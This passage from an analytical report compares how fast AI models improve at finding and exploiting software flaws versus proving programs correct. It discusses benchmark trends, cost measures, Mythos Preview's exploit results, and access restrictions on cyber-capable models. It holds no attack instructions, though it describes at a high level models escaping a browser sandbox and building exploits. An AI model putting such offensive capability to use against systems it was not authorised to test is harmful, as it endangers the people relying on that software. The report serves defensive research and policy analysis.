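The points also show the hardest problem solved, whereas METR's depend on a success rate. A system that solved one five-hour problem and failed 99 others would get the same point as a system that solved all 100. The extra attempts at difficult statements in lf-lean make its best result look even better.

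The graph counts only the time to write a program, not the time to prove it correct, which is its most important limitation as a measure of how fast proof search improves. Theorem Labs had a good reason for this, because it wanted to compare how much working software each approach produces. But if the programs stayed the same size, a prover could learn to complete proofs twice as long without its position on the graph changing.

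Including the proofs would greatly increase the estimate of human time. For lf-lean, Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed about three months to write the Lean translation and 2.5 years to prove it correct. The 2.5-year estimate is shaky. It relies on a survey of past projects, in which teams verified a median of 2,558 lines of code per person-year. Theorem Labs says it applied this rate to lf-lean's 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 years. Applying it to the 6,000 lines of the original textbook code gives 2.3 years, close to the published figure, and applying it to the 25,000 lines of the Lean translation gives almost ten. The 84-year figure is the least sensible because the survey counted lines of verified code, but the other two still differ by a factor of four.

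Even an accurate total would not be a time horizon. Three months of translation spread over 1,276 statements is less than half an hour each, and completing many short tasks isn't evidence that a model can complete one three-month task.

### Why there is no common ranking yet

For three tests, scores exist for models released a few months apart, on the same or nearly the same tasks. They are the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two rates:

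| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Percentage points per month | Time for failures to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (crashes) | 51%, Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 83%, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 6.4 | 3.3 months |
| VERINA (Lean proofs) | 15.3%, Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 62.6%, GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 7.9 | 5.1 months |
| VeruSAGE-Bench (Verus proofs) | 64%, Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 81%, Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 4.3 | 4.3 months |

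VERINA's score rose fastest in percentage points, but its failure rate fell slowest in relative terms, while CyberGym's fell fastest. The two measures rank the tests differently because the tests started at different levels. A model that goes from 15% to 63% gains many points but still fails more than a third of the tasks, while one that goes from 90% to 97% gains few points but removes most of its failures.

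Neither calculation shows how much harder the newly solved tasks were. Time horizons are meant to measure this, but no comparable series exists for proofs. To make one, researchers would have to time experts on a few hundred proof tasks of very different lengths and then run successive models on the same tasks.

Saturation adds to the problem. Models have little or no room left to improve on CyberGym and the longest hacking tasks in exploit finding, or on DafnyBench and the Iris lemmas in proof search. Researchers then build harder tests, on which the same models score much lower. A field can therefore appear to be behind just because its main test is newer.

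The tests also leave out different parts of the real work. CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, and the cyber ranges start the attacker inside the network. The proof tests supply the specification, and several also supply useful lemmas. Fast progress on these tests doesn't show that models are improving equally fast at choosing a target or deciding what a program should do.

Budgets distort the proof results as much as the hacking results. In Vero, with the same time limit, GPT-5.5 completed 27 repositories at its highest reasoning setting and two at its default setting. On the pilot tasks, Tan's direct method solved 12 of 26 for $18.85. The best version of the more elaborate system solved 18 for $132.69, so the six extra solutions cost about $19 each, compared with $1.57 for each of the first 12. A cheaper version solved 17 for $43.51. On 42 VERINA tasks that simpler methods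 had failed to solve, the elaborate system solved seven, at $42.70 each.

### Measuring proof effort in tokens

One proposal is to report the *verification burden*, the effort needed to prove a program correct divided by the effort needed to write it. If a model uses 100 tokens to write the message-reading function and 1,000 to prove it safe, the burden is 10.

People have estimated this ratio for human work, but only roughly. The operating-system kernel seL4 took about four person-years to write and 20 to prove, a burden of five. Tokens are easier to count than person-years, and a fixed model doesn't vary in skill or effort as people do. The measurement would go like this:

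1. Researchers choose one model and one set of tools, and keep both fixed.
2. The model writes a program from a specification until it passes basic tests. The researchers record the tokens.
3. In a separate run, the model proves the program correct. The researchers record these tokens too, including those spent on failed attempts.
4. They repeat this over many programs and report the spread as well as the average.

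The spread might be as much as tenfold between problems of one kind and a hundredfold between different kinds of software. Several benchmarks already run the two stages separately, so recording the tokens would add little work.

In existing results, the measured burden depends on the unit. The human estimates for lf-lean imply a burden of about 10, but the models generated 7 million lines of proof and 1.5 million lines of Lean while working, a ratio of 4.7. In Vero, GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof per repository, a ratio of about 17. None of these figures includes the reasoning behind the lines, which a token count would include.

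The ratio falls if proofs become cheaper or if writing code becomes more expensive, so researchers should report both costs. It is of little use for existing software, because a defender who wants to verify an old C library doesn't pay to write it again and needs to know the total cost of the proof.

That total could also be compared with the effort an attack takes. Researchers could give a model the vulnerable version of a program and count the tokens it uses to find a crashing input, then give it the repaired version and count the tokens it uses to prove that no such input exists. Repeating both measurements with each new model would show which token count falls faster. The result would depend on which programs the researchers chose, and they would need a rule for counting runs that never succeed.

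## How far general-purpose models lift both sides together

Exploit finding and proof search may improve together because the same models do both. To find a flaw or prove a function safe, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out which values each variable can take, use tools such as compilers, and recover from failed attempts. A new model that is better at these things should also do better at both tasks, even if its developer trained it for neither.

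### Evidence from new models

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means able to carry out long tasks with tools. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company reasons that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find and fix that software's flaws. An article on DeepLearning.AI's site, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, a claim that appears in neither Anthropic statement. A general-purpose model can have had some security training, as Xiaomi's models did.

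The size of the jump fits Anthropic's explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the model 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's index of general capability. That index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead in general capability. The general jump could therefore account for most of the jump in hacking, or all of it, since five months is within Epoch AI's interval.

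Longer-term trends look similar too. From METR's data, AISI estimates that the time horizon for software engineering has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for hacking. Both figures exclude Mythos Preview. Given the uncertainty in the hacking estimate, the two rates could be the same. But this comparison is only between hacking and ordinary programming, because nobody has a matching series for proofs.

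The evidence for proofs comes from giving them to general models. Aria, a system by Kan and colleagues, proved every lemma it attempted in the core of Iris and all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard libraries. It uses Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, with a model not specialised for proofs. Earlier systems dictated how the model should build a proof, for example one tactic at a time, whereas Aria gives the agent a whole lemma and lets it choose how to prove it. If Rocq rejects the proof, Aria returns the failed step and the remaining goal.

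A proof engineer who works on CertiRocq, a verified compiler, describes a similar experience in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The engineer had tried to prove one of the compiler's transformations correct, but gave up because it would take too long. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof of it in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the engineer several months by hand. The engineer chose which part to tackle next and sometimes explained the reasoning in English, but wrote no proof code. Only a few months earlier, according to the engineer, commercial models could not handle complex proofs.

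The same essay lists other cases. A Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in a few weeks, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof. Ilya Sergey reported completing a 39,000-line proof about a programming language's safety rules in under a month. In *APAS-VERUS*, Milnes (2026) describes using AI to write 121 variants of textbook algorithms in Rust and verify them in Verus. Milnes found that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing the code and proofs.

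These reports probably overstate how reliable the models are. The people involved are experts who chose their own projects, and people are less likely to write about failures. For the CertiRocq proof, Claude also had a good template, a published proof of a related transformation that the engineer told it to follow.

Three models have results on both sides:

| Model | Exploit finding | Proof search |
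|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Among the first models to make progress inside the V8 sandbox | Wrote the 7,800-line compiler proof |
| GPT-5.5 | The only public model to get past the sandbox in Lee and Brumley's main test | Completed 27 of 43 repositories in Vero, the best result |
| Kimi K2.6 | Triggered 16 of 41 V8 flaws but gained no control | Proved 40 short lemmas, but an open model often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines |

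Kimi fell short on both tasks when they required many steps. In Kan and colleagues' test, it proved the same 40 lemmas as Claude Opus 4.7, though it took about seven times as long. Opus 4.7, however, kept succeeding on proofs longer than 200 lines. In browsers, Kimi could trigger flaws but could not carry out the long series of steps needed to turn one into an exploit.

Three models are too few to establish a correlation between exploit finding and proof search. The two skills could also improve together without depending on general ability, if a developer trained the same new model on more security tasks and more proof tasks. In that case, dropping one kind of task could end the correlation.

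### Why exploit research may suit language models

Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting software flaws for a living. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek argues that it would be hard to design a better problem for a language-model agent than exploit research. The argument has three main parts:

- **Knowledge.** Before it reads anything about the target, a model has already learned the documented classes of bug and how the parts of a great deal of open-source software fit together.
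- **Search.** Most of the work consists of matching code against those known classes and working out whether an attacker can reach the faulty part. An agent can keep doing this without getting bored.
- **Checking.** An exploit either works or doesn't, so the agent can test each idea.

Ptacek adds that a shortage of experts has protected a lot of software. The best researchers concentrated on browsers and phones, where a working exploit is worth most, and left routers, printers and hospital systems alone, but agents can search all of these.

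Ptacek's main evidence is work by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, whose team used Opus 4.6 to find 500 confirmed high-severity flaws. Carlini used a short script and an ordinary coding agent instead of fuzzers or other specialist tools. A second run of the agent checked each report, and Ptacek puts the success rate of the whole process at almost 100%.

Two of the researchers Ptacek consulted had doubts. One expected layered defences to keep exploitation difficult even when flaws are easy to find, and thought the advantage would still go to people who can use formal methods and program analysis. The other pointed out that many techniques have never been written down, so a model may not have learned them.

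At least one result counts against the second objection. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, had privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, but they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique. This is one case, but it shows that a model can sometimes go beyond documented methods.

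### Whether models know proofs as well as bugs

Much of Ptacek's argument applies to proofs. Induction, case analysis and the common kinds of invariant are well documented, a kernel checks the result, and a shortage of experts has held verification back for decades. The CertiRocq proof is close to what Ptacek describes, because Claude adapted a known technique to a new case through sustained work.

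Knowledge from training helps proof search less than exploit finding. Models are trained on far less verified software than ordinary code, and what they learn from it is harder to reuse. A missing length check looks much the same in a printer as in a web server, so a model can recognise it in a program it has never seen. But a proof about the printer needs facts about that printer's own data structures, which no library contains.

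A model can make up for some of this by reading. Aria's agent, for example, could read the definitions and earlier lemmas in files on disk. Its 72 new Lean proofs are only weak evidence that it can manage without examples. The lemmas came from an unfinished translation of Iris, and the model may have learned the ideas from the Rocq version, which already contains proofs of the same material.

General models therefore probably start with more useful knowledge about bugs than about proofs. That gives exploit finding a head start, but not necessarily faster improvement afterwards. As models get better at working from the files they are given, what they remember from training should matter less.

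### Galois's case for verification

In *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois accepts that models have made bug finding much cheaper and concludes that defenders should put their effort into proofs. Galois begins with Mozilla, which used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can run such models too, and they need only one bug that Mozilla missed. A proof could rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Verification has been too expensive for most software, but Galois expects the cost to fall because models are now good at mathematical reasoning.

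The argument depends on models greatly improving proof search, but not on proof search improving faster than exploit finding. If a proof actually rules out a class of attack, a better model won't help an attacker find one in that class.

Galois's argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to software. Its examples are open problems posed by Paul Erdős and the translation of prize-winning proofs into Lean, and in both cases someone had already stated what to prove. The CertiRocq and Iris results are better support because they concern software. Galois, which works on verification, also calls a proof of correctness "the last patch you need", which is too strong given the bugs that testers have found around verified code. Its proposal to start with critical components, such as those that isolate memory or control access, is more realistic.

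Each of Mozilla's 423 fixes removed a bug that an attacker might have used, and Galois has no estimate of how many remain, so the fixes don't show that patching is hopeless.

### Uneven gains from the same model

A gain in general skill can raise two scores by very different amounts. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were released about two months apart, and the score on CyberGym rose from 67% with the first to 83% with the second. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws that a model must turn into working exploits, Cheng and colleagues report that successes rose from 15 to 157.

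One possible reason is the number of steps. Suppose a new model succeeds at each step of a task 80% of the time, up from 50%. On a one-step task, its score rises from 50% to 80%. If a task has five steps that must all succeed, the same improvement in skill raises the score from 3% to 33%, more than tenfold.

The same arithmetic applies to proofs, where a task can be a single lemma or a whole repository. A new model will seem to favour attackers if the exploit tests have many steps and the proof tests have few, or defenders if the proofs are long and the exploit tests are simple crash tasks. Uneven scores can therefore have a common cause, but they make it hard to test for one.

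Mythos Preview's lead is less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them, and the number of steps doesn't explain that difference. Epoch AI gives the example of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. The model found one low-severity flaw in curl and reported four others that turned out not to be real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. When other tools have already found most of a program's flaws, a more skilful model has little left to find.

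Specialised training can widen the gap between exploit finding and proof search, especially for small models. Normann and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model became very good at privilege escalation, and there is no reason to expect it also learned to write proofs. The effect on the largest models is less clear. On Reglang, Aria's ordinary agent did far better than earlier specialised provers, although it also used a newer model.

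To measure how much of the skill is shared, researchers could train one copy of a model only on crash tasks and another only on proofs, then test both copies on both tasks. If the copy trained on crashes also got better at proofs, the skills would overlap in a way that developers can't easily undo. If each copy improved only at its own task, the balance between exploit finding and proof search would depend mostly on which tasks developers choose to train on.

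### What developers train and who gets access

Anthropic has already tried to separate hacking from other skills. It reports in *Claude Opus 4.7* that it experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities, and that the model still improved on Opus 4.6 across a range of benchmarks. The same model proved the 4,257 Iris lemmas, so it was still a very strong prover after those experiments.

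It is less certain that the attempt reduced the hacking skills much. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, including one on which only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 succeeded. Anthropic may have been trying to reduce other kinds of hacking. But if the skill comes mainly from understanding code, a developer can't remove much of it without making the model worse at programming and proofs.

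Restricting access is easier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits, but did not release it to the public. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI also withheld GPT-5.4-Cyber from the public. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The public can therefore use the model for proofs, while the safeguards block some of its hacking abilities.

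These restrictions affect who benefits from the models but not how fast the models improve. They block some defenders, and since October 2026 Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Schneier on Security objects that a private company is deciding which critical systems get defended first.

The advantage is also temporary. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Defenders can use that time to fix bugs or finish proofs, but an attacker who later gets a comparable model can still exploit any bugs that remain.

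### How bugs and proofs help each other

A failed proof can reveal a bug. In the faulty message-reading function, the proof fails because the verifier can't rule out n = 17 and i = 16, the case that writes past the end of the buffer. Someone could get the crashing input from the failed proof without ever running the program.

A proof can fail even when the program has no bug. In the program that collects several messages in one buffer, the proof of `used ≤ 16` failed because of a state that the program never reaches. A tester would keep failing to produce that state, which would suggest that the proof needs a stronger invariant. Testing and proof therefore work well together, because the proof attempt supplies a suspicious case and the tests help show whether it can happen.

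Writing a formal proof can also expose mistakes in an informal one. The CertiRocq engineer had a model formalise about 45 pages of handwritten proof about a language for verifying smart contracts. The work took a weekend, and the model found a small error in the original that the engineer could fix.

A counterexample also saves effort in proof search, because it shows that a proof attempt can't succeed. Suppose a project has 100 statements to prove, 20 of them are false, and a model spends $100 on each false one before giving up. That wastes $2,000. If a $1 test of each statement exposes half of the false ones, the project spends $100 on testing and saves $1,000 on proof attempts. The ten counterexamples also show the developers what to repair.

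Writing exploits helps sort bug reports. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. Maintainers then spend less time on false reports.

Attackers can use some of this too. Anyone with the source code can try to prove it memory-safe and look for flaws where the proof fails, and published proofs show which parts aren't worth attacking. In lean-zip, for example, all the crashes came from code that the theorems didn't cover. But a defender can repair the flaw and try the proof again, and if it succeeds, they no longer need to search that part of the program for that kind of flaw.
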